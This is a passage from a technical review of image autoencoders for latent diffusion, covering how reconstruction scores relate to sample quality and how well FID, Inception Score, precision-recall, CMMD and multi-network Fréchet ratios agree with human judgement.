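| IN-VAE | Yes | 0.26 | 25.65 | 6.56 |
| Stable Diffusion | Yes | 0.73 | 25.91 | 6.33 |
| Qwen-Image | Yes | 1.52 | 23.62 | 6.19 |
| VA-VAE, wide | No | 0.15 | 15.40 | 5.36 |
| VA-VAE, narrow | No | 0.30 | 8.57 | 4.20 |
| REPA-E | No | 0.56 | 12.95 | 4.17 |
| EQ-VAE | No | 0.59 | 20.81 | 6.24 |
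| SoftVQ | No | 0.59 | 15.88 | 5.14 |
| DeTok | No | 0.59 | 11.97 | 4.83 |
| MAETok | No | 0.61 | 6.27 | 3.74 |
| RAE | No | 0.63 | 4.25 | 3.50 |
| DM-VAE | No | 0.72 | 4.65 | 3.39 |

The FLUX.1 autoencoder has the second-best rFID and the worst gFID. DM-VAE has the third-worst rFID and, with guidance, the best gFID.

### What the signs mean

Xu and colleagues summarised the relation between each score and gFID with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 or −1 when the points lie exactly on a straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. They reversed the sign of PSNR and SSIM so that lower is better for every score, as it is for gFID. A score that predicts good samples therefore has a positive correlation with gFID.

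| Score | SiT-B, no guidance | SiT-B, guidance | SiT-XL, no guidance | SiT-XL, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −PSNR | −0.81 | −0.83 | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| −SSIM | −0.78 | −0.80 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| LPIPS | −0.73 | −0.72 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| rFID | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Training loss of the generator | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Interpolated FID | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The first row means that autoencoders with a higher PSNR tended to have a higher gFID, so more accurate reconstructions went with worse samples. LPIPS measures error, so it needs no reversal. Its correlation of about −0.73 means that smaller perceptual errors also went with worse samples.

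rFID shows almost no linear relation with gFID, but that result depends heavily on one model. On Fang and colleagues' figures for SiT-XL without guidance, the correlation is −0.13. Leaving out the Qwen-Image autoencoder, whose rFID is twice that of any other, changes it to −0.51. The two groups in the table also have very different gFIDs at similar rFIDs, which hides the pattern inside each group. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, is −0.9 among the five reconstruction-only autoencoders and about −0.6 among the other nine.

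Two training losses that had improved samples in earlier experiments did badly as scores. The alignment loss from VA-VAE had correlations between 0.09 and 0.17. The loss that Skorokhodov and colleagues used to weaken high frequencies had correlations between −0.70 and −0.79, probably because it includes the ordinary reconstruction error. Adding a loss to one autoencoder can improve its samples even if the loss is useless for ranking autoencoders that differ in many other ways.

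### Interpolated FID

Interpolated FID (iFID) needs the autoencoder but no generator:

1. Encode the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.
2. For each latent, find the ten nearest latents among those of about a million training images, and pick one of the ten at random.
3. Compute the point halfway between the two latents.
4. Decode all the halfway points.
5. Compute the FID between the decoded images and the validation images.

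If step 3 returned the original latent instead of the midpoint, the score would be rFID. Xu and colleagues varied how far the point moves towards the neighbour. The score's correlation with SiT-XL's unguided gFID rose from −0.06 with no movement to 0.37 at a tenth of the way, 0.63 at a fifth and 0.89 at the midpoint. At the midpoint, iFID had almost no correlation with rFID (0.06).

The correlation depends somewhat on how the midpoint is computed. A straight line between two latents that point in different directions passes closer to the origin than either of them. For example, the midpoint of two perpendicular latents of length 1 has length 0.71. Spherical interpolation avoids this shortening by following an arc. With a single nearest neighbour from 50,000 training images, the correlation was 0.78 for straight lines and 0.84 for arcs. Taking each coordinate at random from one of the two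 latents gave 0.74. Searching a million images instead of 50,000 raised the correlation for arcs to 0.89, and choosing among ten neighbours didn't change it further.

The score is therefore fairly robust. But its default settings gave the highest correlations on these autoencoders, so 0.89 may slightly overstate the correlation for new ones.

### Why the midpoints might matter

A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly from a finite training set would produce only copies. Its best estimate of the clean latent behind a noisy latent y is a weighted average of the training latents zᵢ, with weights proportional to

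exp( −‖y − zᵢ‖² / (2σ²) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. (This leaves out the shrinking of the latents that some noise schedules apply.) Suppose there are only two training latents, at −1 and 1, and y is 0.1. When σ is 1, the weights are almost equal and the estimate is about 0.1. When σ is 0.1, nearly all the weight is on the closer latent and the estimate is almost exactly 1. At low noise the ideal estimate therefore jumps from −1 to 1 within a narrow band around zero.

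A real network tends to smooth out such a jump, so some of its samples end up between the training latents. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which diffusion models made new images by interpolating or combining training images, and others in which this produced invalid images. If new samples lie between training latents, an autoencoder should decode those points into realistic images, and iFID measures whether it does.

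Xu and colleagues support this with a theorem that builds on work by He, Qiu and Tao, who found that diffusion samples gather around a set determined by the derivatives of the ideal score function. The theorem shows that, when the noise is weak, this set is close to the line through the two nearest training latents. Along that line, the ideal estimate changes fastest at the midpoint. But the line also runs through the training latents and beyond them, and the theorem does not establish how often samples stop near the middle. The main evidence for choosing the midpoint is therefore the measured correlations.

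Reconstruction can work against this, as in a toy case with two images, A and B. The encoder's noise and rate are fixed, and only the positions of the two codes can change. Suppose the latent has two coordinates, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each, and both codes are centred 3 units from the origin. The rate is then 4.5 nats per image, whichever directions the codes lie in.

If the codes are on opposite sides of the origin, their centres are 6 units apart, and a decoder that picks the closer centre picks the wrong image only 0.13 percent of the time. But the density of latents halfway between the centres is about 2 percent of that at either centre, so a diffusion sample that lands there is unlike the latents the decoder trained on. If the codes lie in nearly the same direction, with centres 1 unit apart, the clusters overlap. The density at the midpoint is then about 10 percent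 higher than at the centres, but the decoder picks the wrong image 31 percent of the time. Minimising reconstruction error leads to the separated clusters.

Overlap helps make the midpoint realistic when neighbouring latents belong to similar images. But if A shows a dog and B a lorry, the midpoint would still decode into a blend of the two. The paper's decoded examples fit this. For the Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 autoencoders, the nearest neighbour often showed something unrelated, and the midpoint decoded into an invalid image. For VA-VAE and RAE, the neighbour usually had similar content and the midpoint looked realistic.

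### How much the correlations can prove

With only 14 models, the correlations are imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of 0.68 to 0.96 for iFID's correlation of 0.89, and −0.57 to 0.49 for rFID's −0.06. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the approximation assumes the autoencoders are independent, but several share the same vision network, and the REPA-E model started from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. Xu and colleagues give no error bars, citing the cost.

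The five autoencoders trained only to reconstruct have the five worst gFIDs without guidance. A yes-or-no label for membership in that group has a Pearson correlation with gFID of 0.85 for SiT-XL and 0.86 for SiT-B, about as high as iFID's 0.89 and 0.85. iFID orders the models better, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for SiT-XL against 0.83 for the label, but much of its success could still come from separating the reconstruction-only autoencoders from the rest. The two groups also differ in network type, latent shape and use of vision features, so we can't conclude from the negative correlation for PSNR that accurate reconstruction itself caused the worse samples.

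Training also lasted only forty epochs, which may exaggerate the differences. Guidance reduces them, with FLUX.1's gFID falling from about seven times DM-VAE's to just over twice. The outcome measure is itself an FID, so any fault FID has as a measure of sample quality also affects these correlations, and iFID may share that fault.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to train the encoder on reconstruction at all. They point out that RAE, whose encoder was trained without a reconstruction loss, had the best gFID without guidance. The evidence doesn't fully support this advice, because DM-VAE, whose training included reconstruction, did slightly better with guidance.

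### Later comparisons on natural images

*Affine Tok* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) computed iFID for 14 checkpoints and found that it correlated with gFID at 0.896 for SiT-XL and 0.856 for SiT-B. The gFIDs came from Xu and colleagues, so this confirms the calculation but isn't an independent replication.

Their own score uses the same midpoints. It passes each decoded midpoint through a vision network and measures how far its features are from the average of the two original images' features. They reason that a denoiser predicts an average latent, which should decode to an image with average content. The score's correlations were 0.960 and 0.946, which suggests that the content of the midpoints matters more than their overall feature statistics.

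Yu and colleagues then trained an autoencoder to meet this condition. Its reconstructions were slightly less accurate than those of RecTok, which has the same architecture (25.83 dB instead of 26.16), and its rFID was slightly worse (0.49 instead of 0.48). After 20 epochs of generator training, its gFID was much better (3.28 instead of 4.44). After 600 epochs the gap was smaller (1.21 instead of 1.34), which supports the suspicion that short runs exaggerate differences. The new score was only about 1 percent lower than RecTok's (51.5 instead of 52.1), even though the early gFID was lower by a quarter.

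*What Matters for Diffusion-Friendly Latent Manifold?* (2026) supports the interpolation argument with another measure. Of four properties of the latent space, the continuity of short paths through it was most clearly related to SiT-XL's gFID across existing autoencoders. The strength of these relations varied between families, and the paper warns that the number of latent dimensions and the architecture may affect some of the measures.

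*Diffusing in the Right Space* ran a more controlled test, comparing autoencoders within families whose members had similar reconstruction quality. iFID predicted sample quality very well in one family but was less stable overall. The paper suggests that scores related to reconstruction varied too little within a family to explain the remaining differences. We would expect this if part of iFID's success among released models came from large differences between types of autoencoder.

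*KVAE*, a report on a series of autoencoders for images, video and audio, measured visual quality with human judgements instead of FID. People compared pairs of generated images, and a statistical model turned their choices into one quality score for each of 14 autoencoder set-ups. The report compared these scores with the rate at which latents become less similar as they get farther apart on the grid. The correlation was 0.906, but the report stresses that this describes the set-ups it measured and does not show that the rate predicts quality for new ones.

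Of three autoencoders that the report examined more closely, the one with the highest PSNR had the lowest visual quality, so FID alone does not explain the conflict. But in a counterexample from the same report, a video autoencoder with 64 numbers per position beat a version with 32 on both reconstruction and generation. The report treats reconstruction, diffusability and sample quality as three separate properties, and leaves open how well the first two predict the third.

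### Partway from reconstruction to generation

Fang and colleagues looked for the point at which a good reconstruction score stops being informative. Their method, generation-aware reconstruction, encodes a photograph, adds noise to the latent, removes the noise with the trained diffusion model, and decodes the result. The amount of noise can range from none, which gives ordinary reconstruction, to pure noise, which gives ordinary generation. The FID between the outputs and the original photographs can be computed at any level.

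| Autoencoder | No noise | Noise level 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Only noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 0.16 | 1.66 | 8.87 | 24.00 | 29.65 |
| DM-VAE | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 2.12 | 3.86 |

These figures are for SiT-XL without guidance. The last column differs from the gFIDs above because it uses different reference images. FLUX.1's autoencoder is ahead without noise, but a little noise puts it behind.

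Across all the autoencoders, the correlation with SiT-XL's gFID rose from 0.01 at a noise level of 0.1 to 0.61 at 0.5 and 0.98 at 0.8. Leaving out any single autoencoder barely changed the correlation at 0.8. But at that level the diffusion model generates most of the image, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. The method also needs a finished generator and took 82 percent as long as computing gFID, so it cannot replace iFID for choosing an autoencoder in advance. Fang and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic.

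They also recomputed iFID and obtained correlations between 0.80 and 0.90 for each generator size. When they pooled SiT-B and SiT-XL, the correlation fell to 0.72 without guidance and 0.64 with it. That drop is unavoidable because an autoencoder has the same iFID whichever generator uses it. The study confirms Xu and colleagues' numbers but is not an independent replication, since it used their trained generators and Tongda Xu is an author of both papers.

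Its main contribution is an explanation of why rFID predicts so little. The square root of FID is a distance, so the direct route from real images to samples cannot be longer than the route that goes through the reconstructions:

√gFID ≤ √rFID + √(FID between reconstructions and samples)

For FLUX.1, √gFID is 5.84 and √rFID is 0.40. The second term, which reflects the difference between the encoder's latents and the generator's, must therefore be at least 5.4. Across the 14 models, √rFID is at most 1.23, so improving rFID further can make little direct difference to gFID.

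Fang and colleagues tested the explanation by changing only the decoder. They trained it to recover photographs from latents that had gone through noise levels between 0.25 and 0.45, much as Qiu and colleagues had done. Without guidance, gFID fell from 16.58 to 12.21 for iMF-B, a small fast generator that uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, and from 9.78 to 7.47 for iMF-XL, the largest version. The adapted decoder reconstructed images less faithfully from ordinary latents. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation that the mismatch in latents harms samples, though the remaining gFID shows that a new decoder removes only part of the harm.

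### Medical images

Bubeck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Medical Image Tokenizer?*, found the opposite pattern. They trained ten kinds of autoencoder at three levels of compression and tested them on 12 collections of medical images, including chest X-rays, retinal scans and tissue slides. This gave 360 pairs of reconstruction and sample scores. The correlation between rFID and gFID was 0.82, with a 95 percent range of 0.77 to 0.86.

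For PSNR the correlation was −0.67. Bubeck and colleagues did not reverse its sign, so the negative value means that a higher PSNR went with a lower gFID and therefore better samples. Both relations held in each of the 12 collections and at every compression level. This matters because some test sets contain only a few hundred images, which inflates both rFID and gFID and could have created a correlation in the pooled data.

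The result contradicts any general claim that accurate reconstruction goes with bad samples, but not the measurements on natural images, because the two studies compared different things. All the medical autoencoders had the same encoder and decoder design, and their latents had the same shape at each level of compression. Only the quantizer, which turns latents into codes, varied (two of the ten kinds used a continuous or softened version). Width, which accounted for much of the conflict between reconstruction and sample quality in the controlled ImageNet experiments, was constant within each level. None of the autoencoders used features from a vision network, so the study lacked the contrast between two groups that dominates Xu and colleagues' sample.

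Reconstruction quality also varied much more than among the released autoencoders. Average rFID ranged from 38 to 148 at the strongest compression, compared with 0.15 to 1.52 for the released models. When reconstructions are this poor, the decoder also limits sample quality, as Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found for latents with too few numbers. Consistent with this, the correlation between rFID and gFID rose from 0.71 at the weakest compression to 0.90 at the strongest. The correlation for PSNR did not strengthen in the same way.

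The agreement may also depend on the features used. Bubeck and colleagues computed a second pair of distances using features from networks trained on each medical collection. The medians of these distances across the collections give a rank correlation between reconstructions and samples of only about 0.2 at the weakest compression, and 0.6 and 0.5 at the other two levels. These correlations are rough because each is based on ten autoencoders.

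Bubeck and colleagues suspect that the images are the cause, since scans of the same organ share a layout and differ only in small details. They took the natural-image results from Xu and colleagues instead of training their own autoencoders on photographs, so their study can't separate the effect of the images from the effect of the autoencoders.

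## Do Inception Score and FID agree with human judgement?

Most of the sample scores in the preceding cases are FIDs, and some are Inception Scores. Both are computed with an image classifier, without human raters. If people would rank the models differently, some of the apparent conflicts between reconstruction and sample quality could come from the scoring. A high Inception Score is weak evidence of sample quality by itself. Studies since 2018 suggest that FID is fairly reliable for comparing versions of one model but can rank different kinds of model in the wrong order.

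### A test with 1,036 people

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared automatic scores with human judgements of 41 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, photographs of bedrooms, or FFHQ, a set of portraits. The models included GANs, diffusion models, VAEs, transformers and a normalizing flow. At least 25 people judged each model, and the 1,036 participants gave about 207,000 answers.

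Participants saw one image at a time and decided whether it was a real photograph or generated by the model. They knew half of the images were real. Each person practised on 40 images, then judged 200 more, and saw the correct answer after each one. The human error rate is the share of wrong answers, so 50 percent means people could only guess.

The table shows some of the results on ImageNet. The last column gives FID computed with features from DINOv2, a vision network that several autoencoders also use, instead of Inception features.

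| Model | Type | Human error rate | FID | Distance in DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, strong guidance | Diffusion | 33.0% | 17.24 | 99 |
| LDM | Diffusion | 30.9% | 4.29 | 112 |
| DiT | Diffusion | 28.6% | 2.80 | 79 |
| ADM | Diffusion | 26.6% | 11.84 | 203 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 21.2% | 4.16 | 228 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 15.8% | 7.94 | 401 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 15.3% | 2.91 | 215 |

StyleGAN-XL and DiT have almost the same FID, but people made nearly twice as many mistakes when telling DiT's images from real ones. ADM's images also fooled people much more often than StyleGAN-XL's did, although ADM's FID was four times as high. Diffusion models had the highest human error rates on every dataset except the portraits, where they were level with GANs.

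Even with the best model on ImageNet, the strongly guided DiT, people correctly told generated images from real ones 67 percent of the time. By Blau and Michaeli's formula for the best possible observer, the total variation distance between its images and real ones is therefore at least 0.34.

FID can be right to disagree with people, because the human error rate ignores variety. Strong guidance made DiT's images more convincing but also more alike. Stein and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different images a set contains. Within an ImageNet category, the score averaged 15.9 for 100 training images, 14.2 for DiT and 5.6 for the strongly guided version. FID was right to penalise the guided version for its lack of variety. But variety did not explain FID's preference for GANs. GigaGAN was further from the variety of the training images than most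 of the diffusion models were, and still had a better FID than several of them.

The study's published figures let us compare the two feature networks on all four datasets. A good distance should fall as the human error rate rises, giving a rank correlation near −1.

| Dataset | Models | Inception (FID) | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | −0.95 | −0.97 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 0.15 | −0.84 |
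| Bedrooms | 8 | 0.17 | −0.98 |
| FFHQ portraits | 9 | −0.42 | −0.38 |

FID agreed closely with human judgement on CIFAR-10, the source of many of the older results in the preceding cases, but had almost no relation to it on ImageNet and bedrooms. Leaving out the strongly guided DiT changes the ImageNet correlation only to −0.14.

Stein and colleagues recommend replacing Inception with DINOv2 in all such scores. The correlations support this for ImageNet and bedrooms, but not for portraits. The researchers chose DINOv2 after testing several networks on these same models, so its advantage may be smaller on new models.

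Neither distance detects copying. Stein and colleagues compared generated images with the training set pixel by pixel and found copies from most of the CIFAR-10 models, but no conclusive cases on the other datasets. They also tested three automatic scores for memorisation. Two gave nearly the same results when the researchers replaced the training set with images the model had never seen, so those two must have been measuring something other than memorisation.

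### How unrealistic images get a high Inception Score

The Inception Score rewards images that a classifier can label confidently, and its formula does not use real images. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) illustrates this weakness with data consisting of single numbers. Half belong to a class centred at −1 and half to a class centred at 1, and each class has a variance of 2. The ideal classifier gives a number x a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)) of belonging to the second class.

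Real data have an Inception Score of only about 1.22 because the two classes overlap so much. A generator that produces only −10 and 10, values that almost never occur in real data, scores 2.00, the maximum for two classes, because the classifier assigns each value to a different class with certainty.

Barratt and Sharma started with random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise Inception's confidence in a chosen label, working through all 1,000 labels in turn. The results still looked like noise but had an Inception Score of 986 out of a possible 1,000. When they started with a GAN's images instead, the score was 900, and the changes did not make the images look more natural.

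The score also depends on which version of Inception is used. Two versions with nearly the same classification accuracy gave the CIFAR-10 training images scores of 9.7 and 10.9. Barratt and Sharma point out that differences of this size could account for some claimed records. They also advise against using the score for datasets other than ImageNet. Inception often labelled CIFAR-10 images as moving vans or milk cans, and its uncertainty about a typical image was 4.7 bits, closer to the 6.5 bits for random pixels than the 2.0 bits for ImageNet photographs.

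For current ImageNet generators, a higher score no longer means more realistic images. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, measured an Inception Score of 232 for real validation images, while many generators score around 300. In a stress test, they trained a generator directly on Inception-based scores. It reached an Inception Score of 660 and an FID of 2.09, but its images had unnatural colours and obvious flaws.

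### What FID responds to

FID does use real images, but it compares them with generated images using the same classifier. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, looked for the parts of an image that affect FID most. They added one generated portrait to a set of 49,999 and calculated how much changing each area of the portrait would change the FID. The most influential areas were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no category for people, so Inception responds to objects it has categories for, such as a bow tie or a seat belt.

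This makes it possible to lower FID without improving a single image. Suppose one feature is 1 when Inception sees a seat belt and 0 otherwise, and that it sees one in 10 percent of real portraits but only 4 percent of samples. With the formula for a single feature, the FID is

(0.10 − 0.04)² + (0.300 − 0.196)² = 0.014

where 0.300 and 0.196 are the standard deviations. Discarding 60 of every 100 samples, all without seat belts, raises the share to 10 percent and lowers the FID to zero. The faces are no better than before.

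Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did this for all the features at once. They generated 250,000 portraits with StyleGAN2, gave each a weight, adjusted the weights to minimise FID, and sampled 50,000 of the images according to those weights. The FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, but images with large and small weights contained visible flaws about equally often. As a check, they measured the same selection using features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. With these features, the distance fell by only 4 percent, from 2.76 to 2.64.

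The same thing can happen by accident. Some GANs use a network trained on ImageNet as part of their discriminator, which may teach the generator to reproduce the features that FID measures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that one such model, Projected FastGAN, produced more distorted faces than a StyleGAN2 with a similar FID, and its distance in CLIP features was much larger. In Stein and colleagues' study of portraits, a Projected GAN had a better FID than StyleGAN2 (3.46 against 5.30) but a much lower human error rate (12 percent against 21.5). StyleGAN-XL also uses ImageNet pretraining, which may partly explain why GANs do better on FID than in human judgement.

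Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID useful. A very high FID is a reliable sign of failed training, and FID is dependable for tracking a training run. When tuning a model's settings improves FID, the images generally improve too. FID is riskier for comparing models with different designs or training methods. The comparison of DDPM's two training losses, which used the same network, is therefore more reliable than a comparison between a GAN and a diffusion model.

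### Gaussian features and sample size

FID uses only the mean and covariance of the features, which would describe their distribution completely if it were Gaussian. Suppose a feature is −1 in half of the real images and 1 in the other half, but follows a standard Gaussian in the samples. Both distributions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the FID for this feature is zero even though the distributions are very different.

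FID also depends on the number of images. Estimating the covariance of 2,048 features takes many more than 2,048 images, and random errors in the estimates tend to raise the FID. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances* (2024) found that FID clearly separated a diffusion model's images from real ones only when it was computed from more than 2,000 images. How the images are prepared can matter as much as the model. Stein and colleagues measured an FID of 5.30 for a StyleGAN2 whose developers had reported 4.30, and traced the whole difference to how the photographs were shrunk.

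These weaknesses probably did not cause the disagreement with human judgement. Stein and colleagues also computed the kernel distance, which does not assume Gaussian features and has no systematic error from small samples. With the same feature network, it ranked the models almost exactly as the Fréchet distance did. The choice of network affected the ranking much more.

### Precision and recall

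A single distance cannot show whether a model makes bad images or leaves out good ones. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, separate the two. Precision is the share of the model's distribution Q that the real distribution P could also produce, and recall is the share of P that the model could produce. Formally, Q has precision α at recall β if there is a common distribution μ such that

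P = β · μ + (1 − β) · (what the model misses)

Q = α · μ + (1 − α) · (what the model wrongly adds)

If the data are half cats and half dogs and the model makes only perfect dogs, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. The answer is less clear if the model makes 90 percent dogs and 10 percent cats. One could say that it makes too many dogs or too few cats. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore report a curve of all the possible trade-offs, which they calculate by varying a number λ:

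α(λ) = sum over all outcomes of min( λP, Q ), β(λ) = α(λ) / λ

For the model with 90 percent dogs, λ = 1.8 gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.56, λ = 1 gives 0.6 for both, and λ = 0.2 gives a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1. The value of 0.6 at λ = 1 is 1 minus the total variation distance.

There are far too many possible images to count how often each one occurs, so the method groups real and generated images into 20 clusters by their Inception features and compares how many of each kind fall into each cluster. Sajjadi and colleagues tested it with real photographs from CIFAR-10, using five of the ten categories as the reference. A set that left out one of those categories and a set that added a sixth had similar FIDs but very different precision-recall curves, because the first set had lower recall and the second had lower precision.

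Later work often uses a simpler version based on nearest neighbours. It draws a sphere around each real image in feature space, extending, for example, to that image's fifth-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere. For recall, the real and generated images swap roles.

This version separates realism from coverage only partly. With DINOv2 features, strong guidance raised DiT's precision from 0.93 to 0.99 and lowered its recall from 0.84 to 0.60, as expected. But ADM had slightly lower precision than StyleGAN-XL (0.80 against 0.82), although people found ADM's images much more realistic. Stein and colleagues conclude that precision measures more than realism, and recall more than variety. When Yang and colleagues measured precision with Inception features, real validation images scored only 0.75, lower than every generator in their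 comparison.

In *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) argue for a return to whole precision-recall curves, because the popular versions of precision and recall cover only the curve's extreme ends. They estimate the curve by training classifiers to tell real images from generated ones, and acknowledge that estimation remains difficult.

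### CMMD

Sadeep Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD in a 2024 paper. It changes both parts of FID, replacing Inception with CLIP and the Fréchet distance with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(real, real) + average k(sample, sample) − 2 · average k(real, sample)

Here k measures the similarity of two images' features, and is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two sets have the same distribution, the terms cancel. With k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the feature that is always −1 or 1 has a squared discrepancy of 0.044 from the standard Gaussian, whereas FID gave zero.

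*M3-Score* (2026), a paper on evaluating generated X-rays and other scans, summarises the tests of CMMD. FID sometimes contradicted human raters, missed gradual improvements, and improved when the researchers distorted the images. CMMD behaved consistently in these tests. Most of the benefit probably comes from CLIP, because Stein and colleagues found that the choice between a kernel distance and a Fréchet distance made little difference. *M3-Score* objects that CLIP learned mainly from natural images, so its suitability for medical use is doubtful.

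### Fréchet distances in six networks

Another approach is to keep the Fréchet distance and average it over several networks. Zhang and colleagues evaluated FeaTok with such an average, which they credit to Yang and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues began with a paradox. Measured against the training images, ImageNet's real validation images have an FID of 1.68. Many generators now have a lower FID than that, although people can still tell their images from photographs. The new score divides each distance by the corresponding distance for real images:

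ratio = distance(samples, training images) / distance(validation images, training images)

It then averages this ratio over Inception, ConvNeXt V2 (a newer network of a similar type), DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. Real validation images score exactly 1.

The main evidence comes from a generator that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned to minimise Fréchet distances directly. A single training batch contains too few images to estimate the distance reliably, so they kept running averages of the feature statistics over many batches. They repeated the fine-tuning with different feature networks.

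| Features minimised | FID | IS | Six-network ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 254.6 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 294.5 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 347.1 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 344.0 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 399.4 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 307.8 | 4.20 |
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 232.2 | 1.00 |

Minimising the distance in DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 features made the FID worse but lowered the six-network ratio by 38, 52 and 57 percent, respectively. Yang and colleagues judged that these versions generated objects with better structure than the version with the best FID did.

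The ratio also reverses some rankings of published models. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the one-step generator Drift-L has a better FID than the autoregressive model VAR (1.53 against 1.97) but a worse six-network ratio (10.92 against 6.70). The reversal is larger in Zhang and colleagues' results, where the autoregressive model RAR-XXL, with guidance, has a better ratio than VAR in Inception features (0.88 against 1.16) but a much worse six-network average (15.07 against 6.75). FeaTok's own lead also depends on which features are used. Its largest DINOv3 version beats BAR-L, the strongest earlier model of its type, in the six-network average (3.08 against 4.11) but loses to it in Inception features (1.09 against 0.61). However, Zhang and colleagues did not choose the sampling settings for these results to minimise FID.

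Generators score better on both FID and the six-network ratio when their autoencoders use pretrained vision features. A generator on Stable Diffusion's ordinary autoencoder had an FID of 2.12 and a ratio of 8.44. With REPA-E, these were 1.17 and 3.04, and with RAE, 1.16 and 3.26. FeaTok's results show no sign that a model gains an unfair advantage when the score includes the network that shaped its latents. Its smaller SigLIP2 version scored worse in SigLIP2's own features than its DINOv3 version (7.52 against 6.50 without guidance).

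In a study by Yang and colleagues, seventeen people compared grids of images and cast 2,929 valid votes. They preferred images from the fine-tuned generators to those from the originals, but preferred real photographs to images from the best generator. This confirms that generated images can have a better FID than real images without being perfect. The study cannot show that the new score predicts preferences better than FID, because fine-tuning had improved both scores.

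The networks also contribute very unequally to the average. For the original generator in the table, SigLIP2 and CLIP account for two thirds of the total, and Inception for about 2 percent. Developers can train on the new score just as they can on FID. *AdvFD* (2026) and *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) therefore also report an average over only ConvNeXt V2, DINOv2 and CLIP. The second paper did not use these three networks in training.

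Papers from 2026 generally report several scores. Yang and colleagues report the six-network ratio, FID, Inception Score, precision and recall. Zhang and colleagues use the six-network ratio as their main measure on ImageNet and add FID, precision and recall. They also report scores from networks trained to predict human preferences and, for images made from text, results on GenEval and two other benchmarks. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), a paper on faster sampling, reported CMMD and a preference network's score alongside FID.

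### Which score should decide

Barratt and Sharma favour the likelihood of unseen data where a model provides it, and call this effective for most applications. Likelihood has an exact meaning in compression, and a model that gives no probability to some kind of image receives the worst possible score. The strongest counterargument is that likelihood depends very little on what a model produces most of the time, as the mixture with 99 percent noise shows. It also barely penalises a model for producing some kinds of image too rarely, so it is a weaker measure of coverage than it seems. Barratt and Sharma reply that the noise mixture matters only in some applications, but generating images is one of those applications.

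Stein and colleagues treat human judgement as the ground truth for realism when images are meant for people. A model that copied its training photographs would score perfectly by this measure, and the strongly guided DiT had the highest human error rate on ImageNet despite its lack of variety. Stein and colleagues therefore measure variety and copying separately. They also note that if the images will train a classifier, the most convincing ones may not be the most useful.

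The case for PSNR is strongest where an output must match a real scene. Denker and colleagues consider invented structures more harmful than blur in medicine and science, and Ledig and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own super-resolution method. But PSNR averages over the whole image, so it can miss a small but important error. In a 256 by 256 pixel reconstruction with a PSNR of 30 dB, erasing a 10 by 10 pixel tumour that differs from its surroundings by 50 brightness levels would lower the PSNR by only about 0.25 dB.

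Sajjadi and colleagues reject single-number scores because different failures can produce the same score. *M3-Score* likewise argues for separate measures of fidelity, memorisation and coverage. The rate–distortion curves of Huang and colleagues and the perception–distortion plots of Blau and Michaeli follow the same reasoning. But two curves can cross, and a developer who has to release one model still needs a way to choose. Theis and colleagues would choose according to the model's intended use. Barratt and Sharma doubt that this will always be possible, because generative models are becoming parts of larger systems whose exact use is hard to predict.
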